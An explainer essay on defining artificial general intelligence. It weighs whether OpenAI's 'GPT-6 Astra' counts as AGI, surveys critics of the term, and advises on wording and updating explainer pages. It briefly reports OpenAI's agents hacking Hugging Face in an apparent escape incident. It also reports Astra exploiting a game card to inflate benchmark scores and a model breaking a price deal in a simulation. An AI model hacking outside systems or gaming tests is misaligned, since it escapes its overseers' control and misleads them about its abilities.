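Blaise Agüera y Arcas has believed since 2023 that AGI already exists, so he doesn't think Astra reaches a new threshold. He argues that language gives a model a much broader range of abilities than it gives a person. Some people with brain damage lose their language but can still do maths or play chess, whereas a language model's reasoning can't be cleanly separated from its language. He adds that today's models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly. This makes the models more useful, but it raises the same question as the ARC-AGI-3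 harnesses, because part of the ability then belongs to the other programs.

### Verdicts on Astra

The table applies nine definitions and tests to Astra, using the public evidence. "Cannot be told" means the evidence is missing, not that Astra is a borderline case.

| Definition or test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: an open-ended range of tasks | Met | In his view, language models met it by 2023 |
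| Hinton: at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Cannot be told | The public tests leave out too many tasks, including projects that take months |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Cannot be told | The tests cover only a small part of paid work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten domains | Cannot be told | There is no published score for Astra |
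| ARC Prize: learns any skill as efficiently as people | Cannot be told | Astra did this in one kind of game, with one harness |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Not met | Marcus knew of no success at any of them in September |
| Bach: learns better than people from far less | Not met | Astra needed an enormous amount of training |
| Metaculus: strong AGI | Not met | The rules require robotic abilities |
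| Nadella: the world economy grows at 10% | Not met | Growth is far lower |

Brockman and Huang could defend their claim with the first definition, but that definition fits ChatGPT in 2023 equally well, so it gives no reason to announce AGI in September 2026. Most of the other verdicts depend on tests that nobody has run or published. A grader could give Astra a ten-domain score fairly quickly, but testing it against the charter would require comparing it with workers in hundreds of occupations.

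### What later results change

AI has since produced major mathematical results. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI.

These results greatly weaken the idea that AI can only do familiar work faster. Todd's claim in early 2026 that AI was still weaker than human experts at novel research is now out of date for mathematics. The results also make the Marcus–Brundage bet easier for Brundage to win. The judges might accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, depending on how much people helped. If AI could also reliably turn proofs into checkable form, Brundage could win with those two tasks and the six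 easier ones, even if AI never wrote a prize-worthy book or screenplay. For the proof-conversion task, the clarified rules suggest testing AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring all 20 to be right.

The verdicts in the table stay the same. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in the ten-domain score, so no proof could raise that score. A proof also does not show that a system can remember last week's meeting or manage a building project. Hinton's definition counts mathematics as one of many kinds of cognitive task.

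It also matters which system did the work. The AGI Society notes that an internal OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, found the Navier–Stokes solution. Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check, and verified it. Checking a proof is a valuable skill, but a different one from finding it, so Astra should get credit only for the checking. Likewise, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence about the system that produced it. If one model finds proofs, another runs a shop and a third writes novels, then AI can do all three, but that doesn't make any of the models AGI.

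## Whether to use the term at all

If Astra counts as AGI by one definition and falls short by another, it may be better to stop using the term. Several heads of AI companies already say they would prefer to. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying that the term wasn't useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). Information Age reports that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before Astra came out. Gizmodo has collected similar remarks from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has "always disliked" the term, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, who calls it marketing "hypnosis".

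### Whether anyone can act on an announcement of AGI

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argued on their site AI Snake Oil in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. Everyone could tell that the bomb had exploded, and it soon helped to end a war. They expect the arrival of AGI to be neither obvious nor immediately important.

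People care about AGI because of what it might do to jobs, science and security, but most definitions describe only the system. AGI's effects also depend on useful products, trained staff, reorganised companies and new laws, which took decades to develop for electricity. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give a hospital manager no reason to do anything differently the next day.

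Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about safety by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves tasks, and power is how much people let it change the world around it. One company might have a model draft payments for an accountant to approve, while another gives the same model the password to its bank account. The second arrangement is much more dangerous, even though the model is equally capable in both.

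They argue that defining AGI by its effects doesn't solve the problem. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which no laboratory test can show. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

One objection is that a government can't wait that long. Capability also limits what a system can do with the power it gets, so a test showing that a model can break into banks is a good reason to act before anyone connects it to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this and want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds successively better AI, but they point out that a system could be AGI without being close to that, or vice versa.

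Events in 2026 support their view of announcements. When Greg Brockman said that Astra had reached AGI, no law required anyone to respond. The US government's review of models before release was voluntary, and Europe had no check before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

The evidence on how slowly AI changes the world is mixed. In September, Narayanan wrote that AI now produced practically all the code at many companies, but that they still needed their engineers and were releasing software only moderately faster. Mathematics changed much more quickly. AI produced major results within months, including OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof is finished once someone has checked it, while a hospital has to retrain its staff to use AI, so "decades" is probably wrong for some fields and right for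 others. But AI changed both software and mathematics without a system that everyone agreed was AGI.

Narayanan also has his own threshold. In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his account of gradual change holds unless something like recursive self-improvement interrupts it. In September he called AI development without human involvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence or compute thresholds. That is still a milestone, but it is more specific than AGI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to hold it back. They therefore disagree with people who talk about AGI mostly about how fast the change will come and what to watch for.

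### Whether the term hides disagreement

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a different argument in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They say the term creates an "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they want the same thing because they use the same word.

Salvaggio (2025), one of the sixteen, describes in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* how the definition of AGI changed during an interview between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They first defined it as a system that does anything a person can do at a computer, only better. After several changes, they defined it as systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs, which Salvaggio says could describe a calculator.

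Salvaggio makes a similar mistake by citing a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If the term has no shared meaning, those researchers may have had quite different machines in mind.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe five more traps. One is what they call "generality debt", which means putting off hard decisions because a general machine is supposed to deal with them later. Salvaggio's example is using more energy now in the hope that AGI will find a way to stop climate change. Another trap is treating a choice about values as a technical one. Researchers who define AGI by economically valuable work treat unpaid care as less important, whether or not they mean to.

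They recommend many specific goals instead, chosen by a wider range of people. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who works on ethics at the AI company Hugging Face, used to work on assistive technology. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that assistive technology aims to help people and that the pursuit of AGI pushes such work aside. Someone who can't speak needs a device that talks for them reliably, whether or not it can do unrelated tasks.

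Better definitions might remove the illusion and let researchers keep the word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that the DeepMind researchers who proposed levels of AGI discuss the disagreements openly, and they can't rule out that such efforts will work. But they argue that "intelligence" and "general" sound so promising that the hype will continue however AGI is defined. Blili-Hamelin also told Hendrix that many accounts of AGI were "incredibly thoughtful", and that the scientific problems the paper describes all exist without AGI, so researchers who gave up the word could still have vague goals.

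The paper is about what researchers should aim for, and an explainer can define AGI without taking a position on that.

Specialists showed little sign of an illusion after Astra's release. The AGI Society and Gary Marcus immediately asked for a definition, and Siegler joked that the only thing everyone could agree on was that nobody would ever agree on one. Aguilera Briones thinks rival users of the term know it is contested and use that to their advantage. The public is more likely to be misled. The Americans who told the Sentience Institute that AGI would come before human-level AI can't have understood "AGI" as most researchers do.

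Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general". They argue that people are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival, and can't see how much they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary program beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that the brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these. Their objection to the name is reasonable, but it hardly affects the common definition, which refers only to tasks that people do.

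### Who benefits from a vague term

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, think the term's vagueness is useful to people who raise money. A company that promises AGI can decide later what counts, whereas one that promises a diabetes drug has to show that patients got better. They quote Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who said AGI was coming "very, very soon" when he was at the White House in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a huge data-centre project. They also mention Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who suggested that we needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

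OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits this account well. Altman said declaring AGI would have no significance, and soon afterwards Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at a product launch. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the term was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which he thinks has to achieve AGI to keep raising funds. The company was then worth more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public.

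But a company doesn't need a vague term to make money. OpenAI and Microsoft's reported threshold of $100 billion in profits was much more exact than the charter, as Hanna and Bender acknowledge, and it protected investors. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, although its leaders dislike the term. A self-interested speaker may also be right. OpenAI's gain from saying "AGI" is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

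Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs that are good only at predicting words, and treat autonomous science as hype. The mathematical results of 2026 make that part of the argument hard to defend. Their suspicion of sales talk doesn't depend on AI being weak, and it is more convincing without that assumption.

### Whether talk of AGI crowds out present harms

Some critics fear that lawmakers will spend their limited time on AGI rather than on the AI that already exists. The web post *AGI Hype* compares the consequences of each choice. If lawmakers prepare for AGI and it never comes, companies can sell ordinary AI under loose rules on copyright, transparency and market power. Regulating ordinary AI would take away some of that freedom, so AI companies have an incentive to keep attention on AGI.

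As a possible example, Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. The ban would have blocked state rules on harms that were already happening.

A reader of *AGI Hype* replied that someone who thinks AGI is close would be making a serious mistake by choosing policies for a world without it. The reader also expected many rules against current harms to help with AGI, because the causes are similar. The post's author agreed that governments should weigh evidence from outside the industry and divide their effort between near and distant risks. Dividing the effort is a better plan than choosing one kind of risk, though the comparison in the post allows only that choice.

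Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" the debate about AI in September 2026 and that grand terms misdirect public concern. But one trigger for those fears was an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The hack was a present harm to a company and also the kind of escape that people worried about AGI had warned about. Neither Sinha nor *AGI Hype* measures whether officials did less about copyright or discrimination because attention went elsewhere.

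Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raises the same concern about public understanding in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. He thinks claims of imminent AGI can obscure what AI is already doing. An explainer can avoid this by telling readers that AI's current effects don't depend on AGI, using an example such as a fake video of a candidate that misleads voters.

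### Reasons to keep it

The best argument for using the term "AGI" in an explainer is that people will come across it anyway. It is in the US defence act, and it was in headlines around the world in September. If an explainer doesn't define it, readers will find another that does, possibly one that lists self-awareness as a requirement. This is a weak argument for using the term in a law or a research plan, where the writers can choose more exact words.

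Todd argues that the human level matters in its own right. An AI that lacks some important human abilities remains a tool. It might let ten accountants do the work of fifteen, but the firm would still need accountants. An AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like adding workers, and companies could run as many copies as they had computers for. It could also do AI research, which might speed up progress a great deal. Todd worries that saying we already have AGI makes it sound harmless, because the world hasn't changed that much yet.

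Ben Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". This is a serious objection because AI abilities are uneven. As Todd accepts, a system could transform science while remaining hopeless at running a shop. The human level matters as the point where hardly any mental work still needs a person, but large effects can begin long before it, as mathematicians have already experienced.

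Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, suggests that systems may meet the different definitions at about the same time, in which case the choice between them matters little. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks language models met his definition by 2023, and in late 2026 the world economy was still growing far more slowly than Satya Nadella's benchmark of 10%. Newman's suggestion may hold better for the demanding definitions, since a system that equalled experts at nearly every mental task could probably do most office jobs too.

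### What could replace it

Todd would ideally replace "AGI" with a more precise term. The candidates below all specify something that "AGI" leaves open, but fewer readers will recognise or understand them.

| Term | What it makes clearer | What it leaves open | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | The size of the effect on society | Which systems could have that effect | Low; Todd finds that almost all searches are for "AI" or "AGI" |
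| Human-level AI | That people are the standard | Which people and which tasks | Easy to understand, but suggests a humanlike machine |
| Powerful AI | Little without Amodei's definition | Whatever the page doesn't explain | Sounds like an ordinary description |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | That learning matters, and that the level is above people | Which tasks are "important" | Very low; Goldfeder and colleagues proposed it in February 2026 |
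| Automated coder | Which workers the AI can replace | Everything except software | Low outside AI forecasting |

The term "transformative AI" suits a page about society better than one about a particular product, because nobody can tell from looking at a new model whether it will transform the economy.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, suggested "human-level AI", which Todd likes because it is obviously vague. The phrase may also better convey how much the machine must be able to do, since people in the Sentience Institute's poll expected human-level AI three years later than AGI. But readers may imagine something that thinks and behaves like a person, when the first systems to qualify will probably be far better than people at some tasks.

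Amodei uses "powerful AI" instead of "AGI" to make his predictions more exact. His definition includes proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, as well as acting on the internet and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this mixes capability with power. A model that could do all the thinking would not meet the definition if its owner kept it offline. The new term also hasn't replaced "AGI", even among careful writers. Salvaggio quotes Amodei's standard of being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and presents it as a definition of AGI.

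The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, names five milestones, which Todd lists:

- An automated coder can replace the whole software engineering staff of a company trying to build AGI.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of such a company's research and development.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of a typical one.
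- A top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of typical professionals, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These are useful because a forecaster knows what to look for with each one. If AI writes all of a company's code but engineers still decide what to build and fix what goes wrong, the company doesn't have an automated coder. Many of the companies Narayanan describes are probably in that position.

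The milestones based on gaps are less exact than they look. Suppose a typical researcher solves ten problems a year and the best one solves 30. The gap is 20, so an AI that leads the best researcher by twice that gap has to solve 70. But we could also measure the gap as a ratio, with the best researcher three times as productive as the typical one. Doubling the gap then means being nine times as productive as the best researcher, or solving 270 problems. A forecaster has to choose between these scales before using the definition.

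The list doesn't avoid the idea of AGI either. Its first milestone refers to a company trying to build AGI, and its fourth is very close to the strictest definitions of AGI. A general reader would also have to learn five names that don't appear in the news stories they are trying to follow.

### The options for an explainer

A page can define one sense of AGI, as AISafety.info does in about a hundred words. This is the best choice for a glossary, since most readers want an answer and will leave once they have it. The risk is that readers will think everyone agrees on the definition. Writing "usually means" is a short way to warn them that a company may mean something else.

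A page can also present several definitions. IBM covers eight kinds, more than most readers will remember. Two or three are enough if they lead to different answers about whether a system counts as AGI. A page about work, for example, could give the common definition and the one in OpenAI's charter, then explain that an AI might outperform people at most paid work but fail at many other mental tasks.

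The remaining option is to explain the dispute briefly and spend most of the page on specific capabilities. Todd's list includes automating coding, AI research, other science and most remote work, and eventually having AI and robots produce their own chips and solar panels. By his practical test, AI has automated AI research if progress would slow down more without the AI than without all the human researchers. An official could get a more useful answer by asking a company whether its model passes this test than by asking whether it is AGI.

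This last approach suits a briefing for lawmakers, who can write rules about a named capability without settling what intelligence is. It would frustrate someone who has just heard the term on the news and wants to know what it means. A page for the general public should therefore start with the common definition, say in the next sentence that others use the term differently, and then describe the capabilities that matter to its readers.

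## Keeping a definition correct as systems change

A page that gives the common definition of AGI and then describes particular capabilities will need regular corrections, because what AI can do changes within months. The definition itself may last for years.

### How a page goes out of date

Many pages mix claims about current systems into the definition. The website What Is AI says that "every AI system in use today is narrow AI, including advanced chatbots", and that no AGI exists. The page has no date, so readers can't tell when "today" was. The claim about chatbots has been wrong since 2023 at the latest, when GPT-4 could already handle many kinds of task. Few people disputed the claim about AGI until 3 September 2026, when Greg Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached it. The writer should remove the false claim about chatbots and, because the claim about AGI is now disputed, say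 who holds which view.

A test can also stop being useful. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave the two models scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score with one of its harnesses. While preparing the benchmark, ARC Prize wrote of the gap between people and machines, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." ARC Prize says that closing the gap on this benchmark wouldn't mean AGI, though some readers will have concluded that it would. Closing the gap is necessary but not enough, just as a driver has to pass an eye test but also has to be able to drive. Anyone whose explainer defined AGI as matching people on ARC-AGI-3 would have had to announce AGI in September or quietly change the definition.

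People also stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from November 2025, recalls that chess was treated as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then mattered much less. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result drew little attention. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that we redefine "real intelligence" each time to keep people special. Sometimes the change is justified, though. Before 1997 it was reasonable to think that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world champion. Deep Blue won without it, which showed that chess had been a poor test.

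Companies can instead lower the bar for AGI. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary to keep people and machines apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to erase it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that at Astra's launch in September 2026, Brockman linked the "AGI era" to the model's ability to use a computer. Filling in forms and moving between web pages are a small part of the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. Brockman also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he once predicted, so he may have changed his mind. Either way, a reader who knew only the charter would misunderstand the announcement.

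Examples of what AI can't do probably go out of date fastest, because one new model can overtake several of them at once.

### Checking a list of weaknesses after eight months

In April 2026 Todd explained why he thought AGI didn't exist yet. He listed things that AI did worse than almost everyone, and two, research and leading a company, that it did worse than experts.

| What AI was bad at, according to Todd in April 2026 | Still true in December 2026? |
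|---|---|
| Managing anything that takes more than a couple of days | Partly |
| Simple web navigation | Probably not |
| Piloting a drone | Unclear |
| Dealing with people who try to scam it | Partly |
| Learning from long experience | Partly |
| Knowing how confident to be | Unclear |
| Finishing a Pokémon game | No |
| Making a sandwich | Unclear |
| Novel research | Not in mathematics |
| Leading a company | Yes, on thin evidence |

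The Pokémon example was doubtful even in April. Google's Gemini had finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025 with a lot of help from its harness, and a Gemini model finished it again around March 2026 with much less help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May. The training data for all of these models included online writing about the games, so the models may do worse at a long game that nobody has written about.

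Long projects are the most important item on the list. METR measures how long tasks take people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It updated the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as Astra now manage tasks that take a person about a working week, but still fall short of people on work that needs judgment and has no checkable answer. Todd's example, organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, needs a lot of judgment.

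A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work on a bathroom. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives an earlier and lower estimate, in which GPT-6 could work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%.

AI has improved at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which a model plays an obscure board game ten times and keeps notes, and only its last two games count. In early experiments, published in July 2026, practice hardly helped. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives when it played ten games than when it played only two. Since Astra's release, the best models have scored above the median human player, but only 13 people completed the comparison. Ten games take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours,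 so the test covers about a week of learning, whereas an employee has to keep learning for years.

Evidence on scams comes mostly from simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year of running a vending machine, during which some suppliers try to cheat. In a related contest between three models, Claude Opus 5 ended the year with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). One rival, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. So a model can make money among competitors that break their word, but a determined human swindler may be harder to handle than other AI models.

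Real businesses are harder. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how that experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. Huxiu reports that one AI-run shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, after it fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without checking. Many new shops lose money, but a competent manager doesn't make those mistakes, and running a large company is harder still.

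Web navigation has clearly improved. OpenAI advertises Astra as the best model in the world at using a computer, though it still fails more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which are harder than the "simple" navigation Todd had in mind. The closest figure on confidence is the rate at which Astra invents facts, which OpenAI put at 4.2%, but that doesn't measure how well Astra can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

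The physical items are hard to judge. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of a robotic arm, a four-legged robot and several simulated bodies, but did not test whether the models could make lunch. The most common definition of AGI doesn't require that ability anyway.

Todd's conclusion could still be right, because an AI that was bad only at long projects and running organisations would still fall short of "nearly all" cognitive tasks. But if a page had copied the list in April, several of its reasons for that conclusion would now be wrong. Some of Todd's examples lasted better than others. Finishing a Pokémon game is a single feat, so it stops being a good example once a model has done it. The definition itself requires AI to manage projects that need judgment for months, so that example will remain good for as long as AI can't do it.

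### Why disagreement grows as AI improves

People argue about whether AGI exists much more now than when AI was weak. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered an explanation by comparing AGI to a distant destination, whose exact boundary doesn't matter until you get close. A driver leaving London for Scotland can head north for hours without knowing where the border runs, but needs to know near the end of the trip if their insurance stops there. The growing disagreement therefore doesn't show that the term never meant anything.

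Hardly anyone calls Deep Blue AGI, and most people who follow the field would say Astra is closer to AGI than GPT-4 is. People argue mainly about recent systems, as we would expect from Irving's comparison. If the idea of AGI were empty, they would disagree about weak systems as much as strong ones, and their rankings of these three systems would have nothing in common. Even two people with the same definition and the same evidence would often reach different verdicts.

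Drivers bound for Edinburgh and Glasgow would show the same pattern, because they can share a road for most of the way before they need different turnings. Someone who defines AGI by paid work and someone who defines it by learning could likewise agree about progress for years, then disagree about Astra. A more exact boundary wouldn't help them, because they have to say which definition they mean. The verdicts on Astra depend heavily on the definition, which fits this explanation well.

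Disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is some evidence that AI is near the boundary, but not of which side it is on. Huxiu draws the opposite conclusion to Irving's, that the disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, since the arguments would stop if it had. This is unconvincing because, if the boundary is blurred, people will argue just after AI crosses it as well as just before. Some will also keep raising the standard, as they did after Deep Blue, and companies with money at stake will keep lowering it. A page therefore shouldn't give "experts disagree" as a reason for saying that AGI doesn't exist.

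### How the OECD revised its definition of AI

Official definitions of other terms have needed revision too. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, defined an "AI system", and lawmakers elsewhere borrowed the wording. The OECD's members approved a new version in November 2023. Both versions appear in gdpr.blog.hu (2023).

| | 2019 | 2023 |
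|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| What the system does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Examples of outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" |
| What it influences | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| How systems differ | Autonomy | Autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" |

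According to *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, the OECD revised its definition to reflect five years of technical change, make the wording more precise and bring different countries' definitions closer together. It dropped "human-defined" because a system can learn objectives that nobody gave it. The 2019 text had treated a common feature of AI at the time as part of what AI is. Defining AGI as "hypothetical" similarly makes its current status part of the definition.

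The OECD's addition of "content" was a smaller change. Karathanasis quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explained that text, images and video technically already counted as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The new word makes it clear that the definition covers tools like ChatGPT.

The revision caused the most trouble for people who had relied on the old text. *OECD's Revised AI Definition* reports that European Union negotiators, then working on the AI Act, suspended their talks on the definition until the OECD had finished. Karathanasis found that the European Parliament's draft was close to the new text but lacked "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness". The next round of negotiations was due on 6 December, only weeks after the OECD's decision. The final act includes all four ideas.

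The Europeans lost time but could still change their draft. The United States had already passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, whose definition closely follows the OECD's 2019 wording, including "human-defined objectives". A company could argue that a program which works out its own goals from users' behaviour falls outside the American definition but inside the OECD's revised one. Only Congress can remove the difference, whereas an editor can quickly correct a web page once somebody notices the problem.

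### Rules for keeping a page up to date

The definition of AGI and the statement of whether it exists should be in separate sentences, so that only the second needs rewriting when the facts change.

The status statement also needs the date when somebody last checked the facts. Even a company's own figures can change within hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found five altered results. The rate of invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% on the first day and later returned to 4.2%. A writer who copied the lower figure that evening would have been wrong, but a date would at least have helped readers work out why.

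Anyone who quotes a definition should name the document and version it comes from, so that readers can check the wording. For example, Forlini described an older OpenAI definition of AGI as a system that does *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must *outperform* people, but only in *most* of that work.

Tests also have versions. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize changed the test's scoring in April 2026 to compare models with the median player on each level instead of the second-best. In January, METR (2026) warned that it couldn't directly compare growth rates over the whole period between the old and new versions of its task-length measure, because it hadn't retested the oldest models.

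A page should define AGI by an ability and use tests only as evidence, because a test's rules can change. In Epoch AI's board game, Astra's scores jumped partly because it exploited a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy. Epoch AI banned the card in September and replaced several models' results. If a page had defined "learning from experience" as a high score in this game, its definition would have changed with the rules. Lawmakers who rely on compute thresholds have a similar problem, because they are using a number as a substitute for ability.

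Finally, the writer should decide in advance what will trigger a review. An annual check is too slow. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, it grows about tenfold in a year. A check every three months would be reasonable, with an extra one whenever any of these things happens:

- A major AI company or a government says that AGI exists, or withdraws such a claim.
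- An organisation that the page quotes changes its definition.
- The best score on a test that the page mentions passes 90%, or the test's rules change.
- A model does something that the page lists as beyond AI.
- A law that defines AGI or superintelligence comes into force.

A trigger should start a review without deciding its result. The writer needs to set in advance what evidence would change the status statement from "disputed" to "yes", such as independent tests on months-long projects in many fields. Otherwise, the writer may be tempted to make the standard stricter after an impressive result or looser after an impressive announcement.

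The change log on Epoch AI's page is a good model. Each entry gives the date, the change and the reason, and some include a warning that older scores are no longer comparable. An explainer could keep a similar log in a few lines at the bottom of the page. Such a note beside Wikipedia's definition might have alerted the editors of The Washington Times to the change, but their topic page still has the old wording.

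## Writing the page and testing it on readers

Keeping a page up to date helps only if readers understood it in the first place. Many explainers begin with something like this:

> AGI is a hypothetical AI that can think like a human.

The sentence is short and sounds clear, but it has four faults.

### Revising a weak definition

"Think like a human" suggests that the machine is conscious, or at least that it works the way a brain does. The most common definition of AGI requires neither. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, distinguish between thinking like people and behaving like them, because a machine can do the same thing as a person by quite different means, such as fixed rules. For AGI, what matters is what the machine can do:

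> AGI is a hypothetical AI that can do mental tasks as well as a human.

Some critics also object to human-like wording because it might make readers overestimate AI. The evidence for this is weak. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 815 people in the United States who read articles about AI. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while another referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on readers' views about job losses, human control and other issues. Articles about the dangers of AI did change people's views, so the experiment could detect a shift. But it covered a single reading session, and its opinion questions weren't about consciousness. The better reason to drop "think like a human" is that it describes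 AGI wrongly.

The revised sentence still doesn't give a range of tasks. A pocket calculator does a mental task as well as a human, and so does a chess program. "Nearly all" excludes both. The definition should also mention long projects, which chatbot users may not think of:

> AGI is a hypothetical AI that can do nearly all mental tasks, even months-long projects, as well as a human.

"A human" could mean a teenager or a Nobel Prize winner. Of the possible comparison groups, people with practice at the task are a sensible choice for a general page. Adding "at least" makes it clear that a machine that does better than these people also counts:

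> AGI is a hypothetical AI that can do nearly all mental tasks, even months-long projects, at least as well as people with practice.

The remaining fault is "hypothetical", which mixes a status statement into the definition. The finished version leaves the word out, spells out the abbreviation and adds "usually", because others use the term differently:

> Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all mental tasks, even projects that take months, at least as well as people with practice.

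This definition would work in a glossary or a news story, but it slightly overstates the certainty because few published definitions specify people with practice. A longer text can separate the common meaning from the writer's own choices.

### What the official writing guides add

The finished sentence has 25 words. *Use clear language*, the British government's guidance for GOV.UK writers, recommends trying to split sentences longer than that. The US government's *Clear and short* recommends one idea per sentence, with exceptions in separate sentences. The definition is still crowded by that standard, so the mention of long projects should get its own sentence wherever there is room.

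The two governments differ slightly on paragraph length. GOV.UK allows up to five sentences, while the American guide cites experts who recommend three to eight sentences and no more than 150 words.

"Mental" replaces "cognitive" in the draft because more people know it. "AGI" has to stay because readers came to look it up. *Avoid jargon*, also from the US government, distinguishes necessary technical terms from jargon using an imaginary machine part, the "brinulator valve control ring". A mechanic needs the part's name, but "tighten" can replace "apply sufficient torque to". The guide also tells writers to define a term where they use it, and to use words only with their commonly accepted meanings. A page that defined AGI as $100 billion in profits would break the last rule, even if it accurately quoted a real contract.

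The US *Plain Language Guide Series* recommends no more than three abbreviations in a document, and preferably two. "AI" and "AGI" already make two, and adding "LLM" would be a mistake because most of the Americans in YouGov's poll didn't know what it stood for. GOV.UK advises against "can't" and "don't" because many people find them hard to read or take them to mean the opposite.

Officials and engineers are unlikely to mind the simpler wording. *Use clear language* cites research in which 80% of people preferred clear English in legal documents, and the preference was stronger among people with more education and specialist knowledge.

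### The page at two longer lengths

This version has 100 words:

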